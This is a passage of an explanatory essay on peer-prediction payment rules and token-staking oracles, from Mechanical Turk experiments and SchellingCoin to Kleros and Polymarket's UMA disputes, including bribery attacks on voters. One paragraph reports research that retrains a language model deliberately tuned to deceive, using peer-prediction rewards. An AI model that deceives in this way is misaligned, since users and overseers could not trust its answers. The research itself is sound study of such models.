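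An organiser can sometimes hide the cue, for example by removing authors' names. Miller and colleagues also suggest calling in an outside expert when a pattern of ratings looks suspicious. If the expert marks a few essays chosen at random, people who judged by length risk being caught. But the organiser is then checking answers, which is possible only where an expert's judgement counts as correct.

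### What paid players do

Miller and colleagues thought that honesty might be the focal point when a rule has several equilibria. Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this in *Trick or Treat* (2014) with a game on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks.

In each round, the players played children who had all visited the same house on Halloween. The house was equally likely to be one of two types. One type gave out M&M's 20% of the time and gummy bears otherwise, and the other gave out M&M's 70% of the time. Each player privately received one sweet and told a clown which kind it was. The clown paid each player based on her claim and the claims of other players. The same three or four people played together for 20 or 30 rounds and could see what the others had claimed, but couldn't talk. In every version with payments based on other players' claims, honesty was an equilibrium.

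| Payment in each round | Games that settled on uninformative answers | Games that settled on honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1.50 for matching on M&M's, $1.20 for matching on gummy bears, less for a mismatch | About 46% on M&M's | About 5% |
| $1.50 for any match, $0.10 for a mismatch | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Four players, no equilibrium in which all make the same claim | Under 5% on a three-to-one split, about 11% on random claims | None |
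| Four players, only $0.15 each if all make the same claim | Under 2% | None |

In the first version, only 8% of games began with everyone claiming M&M's, so most of the groups that ended up doing so learned to as they played. Honest players would have averaged $0.91 a round, while those who all claimed M&M's got $1.50. The second version simply paid players for agreeing, and paid the same for either sweet. Players seem to have chosen gummy bears because these were slightly more common, at 55%. Several wrote afterwards that they had done so deliberately.

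In the last two versions, removing the attraction of a constant answer was not enough to make players honest. Hardly any groups settled on a constant answer, but none settled on honesty either, even though honesty paid an average of $0.50 in the last version. The payment tables were complicated, and in the third version more than half the players seem to have answered more or less at random.

Another 411 people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, and two-thirds of them were honest throughout. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when telling the truth takes no more effort than being strategic.

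That conclusion fits their game well, since a player only had to look at the screen to know which sweet she had. The comparison may overstate the harm in other settings. Players on a flat fee saw no one else's claims, while the others watched the same few people for up to 30 rounds, which made coordination much easier than it would be among strangers who each review a hotel once. Flat pay might also do worse when an honest answer requires an hour's reading.

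Tests of the truth serum have been more encouraging. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes questionnaires that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to know the invented items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. Gao and colleagues also describe a 2012 survey by Leslie John and co-authors, in which more psychologists admitted to questionable research practices when the survey used the truth serum. In these studies, people answered on their own and had no repeated rounds in which to learn a common answer.

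There is also some evidence from opinion polls on an experimental platform called swissnoise. *Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014) found that peer prediction performed about as well there as prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Peer prediction could also handle questions that no later event would settle.

### Tastes and facts

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule works best for routine judgements, such as whether each of a thousand photographs contains a cat, where careful people tend to agree because they are looking at the same thing. It can also work for tastes, as in the film example, if some items are more widely liked than others.

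The truth serum can reward honesty about a single matter of taste, but only if a person's own taste changes her forecast of what others like. *Collective Revelation* uses the example of whether people prefer red or white wine. If everyone knows that exactly 70% of people prefer red, someone who prefers white makes the same forecast as everybody else. Both answers are then exactly as common as people predict, so she scores zero whichever she gives. Peer prediction and Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule also give her no reason to be honest. A vegetarian who knows how rare vegetarians are is in much the same position.

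The surprisingly popular rule is for questions of fact, and using it to choose what people like best could select the less popular option. If 60% of voters prefer A but people had predicted 70%, the rule picks B, which only 40% want. After using the truth serum to pay people for reporting their tastes honestly, an organiser should count the answers. On a question of fact, honest answers can still be wrong, because the payments reward people for saying what they believe. If they have all read the same mistaken textbook, they will repeat its mistake.

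### Newer ways to anchor the answers

Camara and colleagues study people who don't yet know what they like, such as consumers judging a product they have never used. In their method, participants first bet on the average price that the group will say it is willing to pay. Each participant then states the most she would pay herself. The organiser draws a random price and, if it is lower than the price she stated, sells her the product at that random price. She has no reason to lie about the most she would pay, because her answer affects only whether she buys, not what she pays.

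The bets give people a reason to study the product. Someone who learns what it is worth to her also learns something about what it is worth to others. If the prizes are large enough, she keeps learning until her remaining error is unrelated to everyone else's, so the errors cancel out in a large group. The average is as accurate in a good equilibrium as if everyone had been fully informed, while in a bad one it is no worse than a forecast from what people knew at the start.

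This guarantee is stronger than those of the earlier rules because participants may have to buy the product. Someone who overstates her price to match the crowd could pay more than she thinks the product is worth. But the method is expensive, since Camara and colleagues allow the organiser to spend without limit. They also prove that no method can give a similar guarantee for some other figures a company might want, such as how many people would buy at a given price. For group decisions, they suggest that voters bet on the margin before voting, with no reward for being on the winning side.

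In 2023, Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen proposed a self-resolving prediction market for questions that nobody will ever settle. Traders take turns stating a probability, and each sees the earlier ones. The market may close at random after any trade, and all but the last few traders earn more the closer their probability was to the final one.

This resembles a pure beauty contest, except that the order of the traders matters. If everyone is honest, the last trader knows what the earlier ones knew and something more. The law of iterated expectations therefore holds here, though it can fail for the average opinion in a share market, and an earlier trader's best forecast of the final probability is her own honest estimate. The new design still allows an uninformative outcome. If the first trader says 80% and everyone expects the others to repeat it, each trader does best by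 repeating it.

Researchers have also begun to apply peer prediction to language models, whose answers to hard questions may be too difficult for people to check. Tianyi Qiu, Micah Carroll and Cameron Allen score a model's answer by how much it helps a second model predict a third model's answer to the same question. The second model does not have to know the right answer, so it can be much weaker than the models it helps to assess. When they used these scores as the reward for training a model that had been tuned to deceive, it regained most of its lost truthfulness. The method depends on the models making different mistakes. Models trained on much the same text may share a false belief, and an answer based on that belief would help predict the others' answers just as well as a true one.

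## Staking tokens on the majority answer, from 2014

Most of these payment rules need a trusted organiser to collect the answers and hand out the money. From 2014, blockchain developers looked for ways to do without one, and many returned to the simplest rule, which rewards people for agreeing with the majority.

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together, with nobody in charge. It keeps track of tokens, which people can own and trade. On some blockchains, including Ethereum, people can store programs called smart contracts, which hold tokens and pay them out automatically. A smart contract can read data on the blockchain but can't look up facts about the outside world. An oracle is a system that supplies it with those facts, such as who won an election.

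### SchellingCoin

In *SchellingCoin* (2014), Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed an oracle based on Schelling's focal points. He gives the example of someone who wants protection against a fall in the price of ether, Ethereum's currency. She puts 1,000 ether into a contract and a speculator adds 4,000. Thirty days later, she gets back enough ether to match the starting dollar value of her 1,000, and the speculator keeps the rest. If the price has halved, she gets 2,000 ether and the speculator gets 3,000. The contract can't make this split without the current price, and cryptography can't supply it, just as it can't establish whether the temperature in Berlin is 11 degrees or 17.

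Buterin's solution was to ask many people for the price and reward those whose answers fell near the middle. Each participant first submits a hash of her answer, a code that hides the answer but lets others check it later. Once all the hashes are in, the participants reveal their answers. The program sorts the answers by size and gives new tokens to everyone between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

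To explain why people would tell the truth, Buterin imagines two prisoners in separate rooms who go free only if they pick the same number from a list of eight. One of the numbers is 100000 and the others look arbitrary, so most people pick 100000. He calls the truth "arguably the most powerful Schelling point". He adds that police question suspects separately because people can easily match one another's stories by telling the truth, but find it very hard to settle on the same lie.

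This is plausible for a price that anyone can look up. But 100000 is not a true answer to anything, so the prisoner example shows only that people can converge on what stands out. A popular rumour may stand out more than a truth that few people know. People who vote online can also talk to one another first, just as suspects can agree on a story before the police arrive.

Buterin accepted that collusion could break the system. A group with more than half the votes can dictate the answer, and a group with 49% might announce a false one and frighten others into following. In theory, even someone with 1% could get others to follow by offering a tiny bonus to everyone who did, but he thought this absurd in practice because an answer that everyone expects is hard to change.

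He also worried about small distortions. If most participants would profit from a slightly higher price, each can raise her answer a little and stay near the middle, and those who foresee this will raise theirs too. One remedy is to ask for the price on a particular exchange at a particular minute, so that honest answers are identical, but this gives that exchange a lot of influence. Another is to round the price to two significant figures.

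### What the staking rule pays

In many later systems, people choose between two options and risk their own tokens on the choice. Ito (2024), in *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics*, describes the basic rule of token staking. People lock up tokens to back "accept" or "reject", the side with more tokens wins, and its members share everything both sides staked.

Suppose n people each stake s tokens and k of them end up on the losing side. The n − k winners divide ns tokens. After subtracting her own stake, each winner has gained:

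ns/(n − k) − s = sk/(n − k)

With 100 people who each stake 10 tokens, the results are as follows.

| Number of losers | Gain for each winner | Loss for each loser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | – |
| 10 | 1.11 | 10 |
| 30 | 4.29 | 10 |
| 49 | 9.61 | 10 |

Voters earn nothing from a unanimous vote, however carefully they studied the question. The winners gain sk in total, which is what the losers lose, so the voters as a group earn nothing from the stakes, whether their answer is right or wrong.

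A voter's own opinion matters only if it helps her predict the result. Let q be the chance that "accept" wins. Let a be the share of voters who back "accept" if it wins, and r the share who back "reject" if that wins. In a large vote, where she can ignore the effect of her own stake, she expects to gain:

Backing "accept": s(q/a − 1)

Backing "reject": s[(1 − q)/r − 1]

If she expects the margin to be similar whichever option wins, she should back the likelier one. But the winners divide the pot, so a narrow victory pays each of them more than a landslide. If "accept" would win by 90 to 10 and "reject" by only 55 to 45, she should prefer "reject" even when "accept" has a 60% chance of winning. On a stake of 10 tokens, she expects to lose 2.7 by backing "reject" and 3.3 by backing "accept", so not staking is better than either. Staking is profitable on average only if her option's chance of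 winning is greater than the share of voters she expects to back it if it wins.

This makes honesty easier to sustain in the earlier example with two possible populations, but gives some people a reason not to vote. In that example, a person who likes B thinks it equally likely that 80% of people like A and that only 40% do. If a large crowd votes honestly, staking on A returns 0.5/0.8, or 63%, of her stake on average, and staking on B returns 0.5/0.6, or 83%. If she votes, she should therefore choose B, whereas a prize for matching one random person led her to choose A. But she loses part of her stake on average either way, so she would do better not to vote.

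But she still expects to lose a sixth of her stake, while someone who likes A expects to gain about 7%. If nobody who likes B takes part, A wins unanimously, even in the population where 60% of people like B, and nobody earns anything.

*Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019) requires that people who operate an oracle not expect to lose by doing so. If the system only redistributes stakes, voters lose on average as soon as voting takes any effort. Ito concludes that a system has to issue new tokens to get people to take part.

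### Fake accounts and careless votes

Designers have good reasons to accept these drawbacks. Anyone can open a thousand blockchain accounts, so one person could easily capture a system that gave each account one vote. This is called a Sybil attack. If each token carries one vote, a person with 1,000 tokens has the same power whether she keeps them in one account or a thousand, though a rich holder has many votes. Ito mentions projects that check people's social media accounts or scan their irises instead, but these depend more on whoever does the checking.

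Stakes also discourage people from voting without looking at the question. Lesaege, George and Ast (2021), in *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2*, calculate how large a deposit this takes in Kleros, an Ethereum system in which token holders act as jurors. Parties to a dispute pay a fee of f for each of M jurors. Jurors on the losing side forfeit a deposit of D, and those on the winning side share the fees and the lost deposits. A juror who studies the case, at a cost of e, finds the winning answer with probability p, and a juror who guesses finds it with probability t. If the others all study the case, their expected earnings are:

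Studying: (f + D)[1 − (1 − p)^M] − D − e

Guessing: (t/p)(f + D)[1 − (1 − p)^M] − D

Suppose there are three jurors and the fee is £10. Studying costs £4 and finds the winning answer 90% of the time, while guessing finds it 60% of the time. With a £30 deposit, a juror who studies earns £5.96 on average and one who guesses loses £3.36. If guesses are right 80% of the time, perhaps because customers usually win, the deposit has to be over £79 to make guessing unprofitable.

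The calculation depends on the other jurors doing their work. If they always side with the customer without reading anything, a careful juror who finds for the contractor loses her deposit.

### Ito's defence

Ito acknowledges that people may stake on what they expect others to believe, which makes it hard to draw out their true beliefs. But Ito suggests the problem is "critical in theory but less so in practice", because experiments and behavioural game theory have shown that even a Keynesian beauty contest can have a unique Nash equilibrium.

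Ito cites Schelling's book and the salience experiments of Mehta and colleagues for this. The experiments used coordination games with many equilibria. Two players who both wrote 1 were in equilibrium, and so were two who both wrote 7. Players often chose the same answer, which made it a focal point but not the only equilibrium. Number-guessing games have only one equilibrium when p is below 1. Staking on the majority answer is closer to the game with p = 1, which has as many equilibria as there are choices, according to a footnote in Ito's survey.

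A weaker version of the argument is that real voters will usually converge on one answer, even if there are many equilibria. This is reasonable for well-known facts, but it doesn't show that people will report what they believe. When Mehta and colleagues paid people for matching each other's answers, the most common colour changed from blue to red, so the result no longer showed which colour people usually name.

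### A bribe that costs nothing

In January 2015 Andrew Miller thought of an attack that does not depend on changing anyone's expectations. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a vote in which everyone who sides with the majority earns a reward of P. The true answer is no, but a briber wants yes to win. She promises to pay everyone who votes yes slightly more than P, but only if yes loses.

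With a reward of 10 tokens and a promise of 11, a voter faces these payoffs.

| | She votes no | She votes yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most others vote no | 10 | 11 |
| Most others vote yes | 0 | 10 |

A voter does better by voting yes whatever the others do. If all the voters realize this, yes wins, the system pays them their usual 10 tokens, and the briber pays nothing. Even a voter who is certain the bribe will fail has a reason to accept it, because the briber has promised to cover her loss.

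The voters have to believe the promise, so the briber can back it by locking the money in a smart contract. At most 50 of 101 voters can vote yes and lose, so she needs to lock up only 550 tokens. She gets them all back if the attack works.

Under the staking rule, the briber also has to compensate voters for lost stakes. If 101 people each stake 10 tokens and 50 of them lose, each loser gives up 10 tokens and misses a gain of 9.8. Promising each voter 20 tokens is therefore enough to win them all over, and the briber has to lock up 1,000 tokens to cover 50 losers. Staking makes the attack harder to finance, but the briber still pays nothing if it succeeds.

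Buterin pointed out that Bitcoin has the same weakness. Miners use computing power to add blocks of transactions to Bitcoin's record. At the time, they earned 25 bitcoins for a block on the version of the record that prevailed and nothing for a block on any other. An attacker who promised 25.01 bitcoins to everyone who mined a losing version could, in theory, make that version win and reverse old payments. Bitcoin had survived anyway, perhaps because enough miners were altruistic that no attacker could be sure of success. Buterin thought voting systems might survive for the same reason.

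The forum post *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* mentions another possible protection, which extends the basic design by paying voters in a token that will lose value if people stop trusting the oracle. A large holder then has a strong reason to refuse the bribe. A small holder has less reason, because she keeps the whole bribe but shares the damage with everyone else who owns the token.

Somebody who would be hurt by a false answer could make an opposing promise to compensate people who vote "no" if "no" loses. With equal promises on both sides, each voter earns 11 in the minority and 10 in the majority, so she wants to be in the minority. The bribe no longer guarantees a false answer, but voters still have no financial reason to prefer the true one.

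### Deposits, hidden votes and appeals

Paul Sztorc, who designed a similar system called Truthcoin, proposed taking more from the minority when the vote is close. At 51 to 49, the minority would lose its entire deposit. A briber would then have to offer more than the deposit, which could be many times the reward for a single vote. Buterin thought this might work if nobody was rich enough to make such a promise.

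He found other defences less convincing. In one, the voters in each round decide who deserved a reward in the previous round, so a briber has to corrupt every later round too. But if she pays enough to guarantee control of one distant round, voters in all the rounds before it have a reason to cooperate with her.

Voters could also try to exploit the briber. If 60 out of 100 vote for the truth and 40 for the lie, the truth wins and the 40 collect their bribes. But each of the 60 earns 10 tokens and could earn 11 by switching, so the arrangement does not last.

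Hiding the votes until everyone has voted prevents simple copying. On most blockchains, people can watch the votes as they come in, and the political scientists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Andrew Hall warn in a16z crypto's *The problem with slashing or majority rewards* that late voters will join the leading side. Hashing the votes hides them, but on a yes-or-no question, anyone could hash both possible answers and see which one matched. Each Kleros juror therefore combines her answer with a secret random number before hashing it.

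Lesaege and colleagues note that a juror can still reveal her vote by publishing her secret number early, or by locking up money in a contract that destroys it unless she votes as promised. Votes also become public after the count, so a briber can see whom to pay.

Truthcoin keeps votes anonymous and gives voters a reason to deceive attackers. According to Kauri's *On Oracles and Schelling Points*, a voter gains by telling attackers that she will join them and then voting honestly. Under the staking rule above, an honest voter gains 9.61 tokens when 49 out of 100 voters lose and nothing when everyone is honest, so she benefits when more attackers fail. An attacker can therefore never be sure how many of the people who promised to join the attack will do so.

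Kleros also allows appeals. Each new panel has twice as many jurors as the last, plus one, so a case that starts with three goes to 7, 15, 31 and then 63. Who gets paid in every round depends on the final result. If two of the first three jurors take a bribe and the third is proved right on appeal, she collects all three £10 fees and both £30 deposits, a total of £90. Jurors who suspect their colleagues are corrupt therefore have a good reason to vote against them.

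But somebody has to pay for the larger panels. At £10 a juror, the fourth appeal alone costs £630, which is more than many small disputes are worth. Kleros lets outsiders help pay for an appeal in return for a share of the other side's money if the side they back wins.

Appeals also don't remove the beauty contest, because a juror still has to predict other jurors' opinions, those of the final panel instead of her own. If she expects the final panel to share a popular mistake, she has an incentive to vote for it.

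### Splitting the system

Buterin thought the weakness did not depend on the particular voting rule. *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015) compares a vote in which the truth is B and 20% of voters lie with one in which the truth is A and 80% lie. Both produce 80% for B, so a program that receives only the votes cannot tell them apart, though people outside the system often can.

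His remedy is to split the system in two when voters disagree. One copy treats A as correct and rewards those who voted for it, and the other does the same for B. Each copy has its own tokens, and users choose which copy to bring their questions to. If they avoid the copy that liars control, its tokens become almost worthless.

Users could not make this choice for every question, so Buterin suggests splitting only when somebody raises an alarm by putting down a large deposit, such as 50 times the normal reward P. This challenger votes against the majority and, if she is right, wins twice her deposit from the voters who lied. An alarm also raises the stakes for the other voters, who gain 5P for a correct answer and lose 10P for a wrong one. The table shows the main payoffs when the truth is A, assuming that everyone moves to the honest copy.

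| What the others do | Vote A | Vote B | Challenge the majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most vote A, no alarm | P | 0 | −60P |
| Most vote A, somebody raises the alarm | 5P | −10P | – |
| Most vote B, no alarm | 0 | P | 55P |
| Most vote B, somebody raises the alarm | 5P | −10P | – |

A voter's best response is to challenge the others if most of them lie and to join them if most tell the truth. Honest voting is therefore the only equilibrium.

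This is a much stronger result than a focal point can give, but it depends on users, who must recognise the honest copy and also want the copy that other people will use. *Forking in effort-intensive Schelling game systems*, a forum post about Kleros, connects this with Keynes's argument about patient investors. Kleros tokens earn fees only if people bring their disputes to it, and people will probably avoid a court that makes outrageous decisions. This dependence on real usefulness makes the system less of a pure beauty contest. But users may also avoid a fairer copy if only a few per cent of the community has joined it.

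Software that relies on an oracle can't determine which copy is honest. Buterin suggests that it follow the copy whose tokens have the higher price. Token traders then decide which copy that is, and they have the same reasons as Keynes's professionals to guess what other traders will do.

In 2021, Kleros had no built-in way to split into separate versions. Lesaege and colleagues proposed a final vote in which each token holder could state how many others must leave before she would leave the main version too. This would let holders who considered a ruling corrupt leave with a small group, while those who considered it only mildly wrong could stay.

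### What a computer can check

Ethereum itself has relied on staking since 2022. Holders called validators lock up ether and vote on new blocks of transactions. This resembles an oracle vote, but a computer can check most of what makes a block valid, such as whether the sender of a payment owns the money. If a validator signs two conflicting blocks, her signatures prove it, so the system can destroy part of her stake without asking the majority who was right. Oracle voters who report a false temperature for San Francisco leave no such proof.

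Validators have to agree on which valid block comes next. Agreement is most of what users want here, because almost any order of payments will do if everyone accepts it. Rewarding validators for agreeing therefore hides little information that users want.

SchellingCoin could also check some long calculations. Buterin proposed having one computer do the work and several others repeat a random 1% of it, with harsh penalties for errors. The voters can run the same program and get the same answer, so an honest voter has good reason to expect other honest voters to agree.

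Judgements of quality are much harder. In a token-curated registry, token holders vote on what belongs on a list, such as good restaurants or websites suitable for advertising. The hope is that holders will choose well because a good list makes their tokens more valuable, as Wang and Krishnamachari (2018) explain in *Enhancing Engagement in Token-Curated Registries via an Inflationary Mechanism*. In their version, the majority also takes the minority's stakes. They cite an earlier analysis which found that good and bad decisions can both be equilibria.

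Kleros takes many cases of this kind, such as whether a programmer's website was good enough to deserve payment. In Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Kleros*, a critic objects that what stands out to people depends on the time, the place and the people. In a response that the laboratory published, Kleros distinguished the question of a chicken's weight from the question of whether it should win a beauty pageant. Kleros sees its work as closer to the pageant, but says that evidence and norms guide jurors, so some outcomes will seem fairer than others.

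Written norms should help if all jurors read the same ones, because they give everyone a common reason to choose an answer. They may also lead a juror to vote for the conventional interpretation of a rule when she thinks another is better.

The list of options can also create a misleading focal point. Lesaege and colleagues imagine jurors who think a contractor deserves more time and must choose between seven, eight or nine more days. Because the honest answers are similar, a single dishonest option may stand out and attract votes from jurors who only want to match. Tianjin had the same advantage in the card experiment, where it appeared with two obscure presidents.

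### Weighting votes by tokens

Tsoukalas and Falk (2020), in *Token-Weighted Crowdsourcing*, study a different problem, which is that people with many tokens do not necessarily have the best information. This problem arises even when nobody earns anything for joining the majority. In their model, token holders estimate the quality of a product, and the platform averages their estimates, giving more weight to people with more tokens. Everybody wants an accurate result, because the platform's tokens become more valuable as the average gets closer to the truth.

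Suppose one person holds 80% of the tokens and another holds 20%, and their private ratings are equally reliable. Both start from a very uncertain guess of 50. The large holder's rating is 60 and the small holder's is 40, so the best estimate is 50. If both report honestly, the platform weights their ratings by tokens and gets 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56.

They can correct this by misreporting. If the large holder moves her report towards the starting guess, to 56.25, and the small holder exaggerates hers to 25, the weighted average is 50. This is why Tsoukalas and Falk find that token weighting generally discourages truthful voting. These voters misreport to help the platform, not to match one another as they would in a beauty contest.

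The correction works perfectly only if everyone takes part. If the large holder honestly reports 60, the small holder, who doesn't know that rating, can do no better than report 40. Tsoukalas and Falk show that a single truthful voter prevents the best possible result, and that a platform with truthful voters would generally do better to count everyone equally. They conclude that if such platforms succeed, they do so despite token weighting. Their model suits ratings and investment amounts better than yes-or-no votes, where people can't exaggerate.

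Platforms often advertise that large holders will work harder because they have more at stake. The model supports this, but the extra effort comes from gaining more from an accurate platform, and large holders would make it even if every holder's vote counted equally. Their effort is therefore not a reason to give them more votes. The practical obstacle to counting votes equally is fake accounts, which led designers to count tokens instead.

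### Paying people whichever side they take

Bueno de Mesquita and Hall examine whether rewarding the majority is a sensible way to buy careful votes. Suppose everyone initially thinks that option A is right with probability q, which is above one half, and that anyone who studies the question learns the answer. If the others study it, a voter who does the same is sure to be in the majority, while a voter who guesses A is in the majority with probability q. To make studying worthwhile, the reward has to be at least:

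cost of studying / (1 − q)

In the paper's example, a project wants three people to vote and two of them to study the question, and q is 60%. Since the project can't observe people's costs, it bases the reward on the $11 that studying would cost the next person in line. It pays each of the two careful voters $11/0.4 = $27.50. The third person gets $16.50 just for voting, because if she got less, she would do better by posing as a careful voter and guessing. The project pays $71.50 in all, although voting and studying cost the three people only $23.

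If q were 95%, the reward for each careful voter would have to be $220. Majority rewards are therefore most expensive when people already expect a particular answer, which is also when voters in an ordinary beauty contest are least likely to report a surprising private discovery. Even this reward doesn't guarantee careful votes, because there is still an uninformative equilibrium in which nobody studies anything.

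Bueno de Mesquita and Hall advise against both majority rewards and slashing (taking part of a voter's stake when she ends up in the minority). They suggest paying for participation instead, but only to accounts that have contributed to the project before or that lock up their tokens for a long time. People then earn the same whichever side they take, so the payment gives them no reason to hide their opinions. It gives them no reason to study the question either, although those who lock up their tokens for a long time will lose money if bad decisions reduce the tokens' value.

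Wang and Krishnamachari propose a compromise for token-curated lists. The majority still takes the minority's stakes, but every voter also receives new tokens in proportion to those they already hold. They simulated 100 people voting on 50 items. Informed voters were right 85% of the time and uninformed voters 15%, which is worse than chance.

When 90% of the voters were informed, the list became more valuable, and issuing new tokens at a rate of 2% per vote made informed, active voters the richest. When only 10% were informed, the uninformed majority won the stakes, but the list and its tokens were worthless. The simulated voters never tried to guess what others would do, so the results show who profits from the rule but not whether it makes people honest.

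Wang and Krishnamachari warn that paying a high rate for participation could draw in too many uninformed voters and make the list worse. When they raised the rate to 5% in their simulation, uninformed people who voted often became richer than informed people who seldom voted. The simulation could not test whether a high rate would draw in more uninformed voters, because it fixed in advance how likely each person was to vote.

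## Token votes on real disputes, 2018 to 2026

Since 2018, people have used votes like these to settle real bets and contracts. That year Kleros began drawing juries on Ethereum, and the betting market Augur opened, letting token holders stake on competing answers to a disputed question. Most of the evidence comes from Polymarket, where people trade shares in the answers to questions about elections, wars, sport and prices. A "Yes" share pays $1 if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no, so a false answer pays the wrong traders.

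### From a proposal to a token vote

Polymarket sends its disputes to UMA, an oracle in which people who hold the UMA token vote on the answer. According to Polymarket's instructions, somebody first proposes an answer and puts down a bond, usually $750. Anyone can then challenge the answer within two hours by putting down the same amount. If nobody does, the answer stands, and the proposer gets back the bond and a reward, which PolymarketGuide's *UMA Oracle* puts at $2. A proposer who is wrong or too early loses the bond. One lost bond equals the rewards from 375 successful proposals, so if others challenge every wrong answer, proposing is profitable on average only for someone who is at least 99.7% sure.

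A first challenge restarts the process with a new proposal. If somebody challenges that one too, traders and voters have 24 to 48 hours to argue and post evidence on the chat service Discord. People who have staked UMA then vote for about two days. They submit hidden votes and reveal them afterwards, as Kleros jurors do. Votes count in proportion to tokens, and an answer needs 65% to pass. Those who vote for the losing answer lose part of their stake, as Kota (2026) notes in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*. UMA also penalises people who miss a vote.

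Although the ballots are hidden, anyone can read the argument on Discord before voting starts. A large holder who announces a view there gives other voters a public signal that they have a reason to follow even if they disagree.

### Drawing a jury

In UMA, anyone with staked tokens can vote on every question. Kleros instead draws a few jurors at random from people who have staked its token, and those with more tokens are more likely to serve.

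Kleros draws jurors at random, which limits what a rich minority can do. In UMA, a person with 30% of the votes has 30% in every dispute. In Kleros, a person with 30% of the staked tokens has about a 22% chance of filling at least two of the three seats on a first jury. On a panel of 63, which a case reaches after four appeals, her chance of a majority is less than one in 2,000. But if she holds more than half the tokens, larger panels make her more likely to win.

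In *SoK*, a survey of decentralised prediction markets, Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025) cite concerns about large token holders as a reason for secret ballots, random panels and bigger panels on appeal. They add that Polymarket could replace UMA with Kleros fairly easily, because its oracle is a separate module.

### How often people dispute an answer

Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, traced 159,447 proposed answers on Polymarket up to the end of November 2025 and found 1,604 disputes, a rate of 1%. Only 253 of these disputes came after an earlier restart, which is when a token vote can decide the market. That is 0.16% of proposals, close to the 0.2% of contracts that a Polymarket spokeswoman gave in Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*.

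Many disputes are only about timing. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, examined 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026. In 54%, the voters decided that somebody had proposed an answer too early. They chose yes in 25%, no in 19% and "unknown" in 2%. There are far more votes than decisive disputes, probably because token holders also vote on the proposal that was set aside after the first challenge. That vote does not affect the market, which follows the newer proposal, as the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) explains in an audit of UMA's code.

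If 1% of answers are disputed, some of the other 99% may still be false. Nobody will challenge a false answer if nobody notices it, or if those who do expect the voters to uphold it. The few disputes can also involve a lot of money. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, counted 558 disputed markets among 140,582 by October 2025, with $972 million of trading between them.

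### A mineral deal, a suit and a late announcement

Three contested questions show different ways for a vote to go wrong, or to look as if it has.

| Question | Trading volume | Point in dispute | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Ukraine agrees to Trump mineral deal before April?" (2025) | $7 million | Whether there was an agreement yet | Yes |
| "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" (2025) | $242 million | Whether his jacket and trousers were a suit | No |
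| "MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026?" | Over $60 million | Whether news of the sale also had to meet the deadline | No |

Trading volume counts every resale, so the amount of money that depended on each result was smaller than the volume. Each winning answer needed at least 65% of the vote under UMA's rule.

The vote on the mineral deal is the clearest failure. Liu and colleagues write that public evidence showed no qualifying agreement when somebody proposed "Yes", and that UMA accepted the answer anyway. The price of a "Yes" share rose from 9 cents to a dollar between 24 and 25 March 2025. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that one large holder of UMA cast many of the "Yes" votes. Polymarket admitted that the result went against its users' expectations but paid no refunds.

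Neither the facts nor the wording explains that result well. The large holder may have bet on "Yes". Smaller voters may have been persuaded, or may have thought "No" was right but expected to lose part of their stake if they voted for it. Rahman and colleagues cite the case when they warn that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth once a large holder visibly backs a false answer. The vote count doesn't show who believed "Yes" was right and who only expected it to win.

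In the suit dispute, everyone could see the facts. The Ukrainian president went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Rahman and colleagues describe a single-breasted jacket with patch pockets and matching trousers, and say that the press wavered over whether to call it a suit. According to Wen and colleagues, some traders rejected the label because there was no tie or matching set. Much like Keynes's competitors, the voters were looking at photographs and guessing how others would judge them.

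Many traders who lost blamed large holders of UMA tokens. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* points out that all UMA tokens were worth only $95 million at the time. UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur rejected the claims of manipulation. Voters could have chosen "No" because they read "suit" strictly, because they expected others to choose it or because they had bet on it, and the ballots would have been the same in each case. Market writers have since become more careful. Rahman and colleagues mention a later question about whether Trump and Putin would hug, which included a paragraph defining a hug.

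The third case concerned Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy), a company that owns a large amount of bitcoin. The Defiant (2026) reports that the company sold 32 bitcoins for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May, but disclosed the sale on 1 June. Traders who had bet on "Yes" pointed out that the sale met the deadline. Traders who had bet on "No" replied that nobody could confirm the sale until after the deadline.

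Polymarket took the second view. On 1 June it stated in a note added to the market that confirmation outside the time frame "does not qualify", according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*. Under Polymarket's instructions, such notes cannot change a question's fundamental intent, but voters should take them into account. Even a voter who thought "Yes" was correct now had good reason to vote "No", because she could expect the others to follow the note. The wording, as Polymarket had clarified it, probably decided the vote, though we can't tell how many voters agreed with that reading. Traders sued Polymarket over the ruling in July, alleging that people could manipulate the process, as Vigna (2026) reports in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*.

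Later disputes have involved larger sums. In June 2026, traders in a $345 million market on peace with Iran disputed whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent", according to Dina's *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (2026). Two months earlier, bets of over $170 million on a US-Iran ceasefire had led to a similar argument, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026).

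### Voters who have bets

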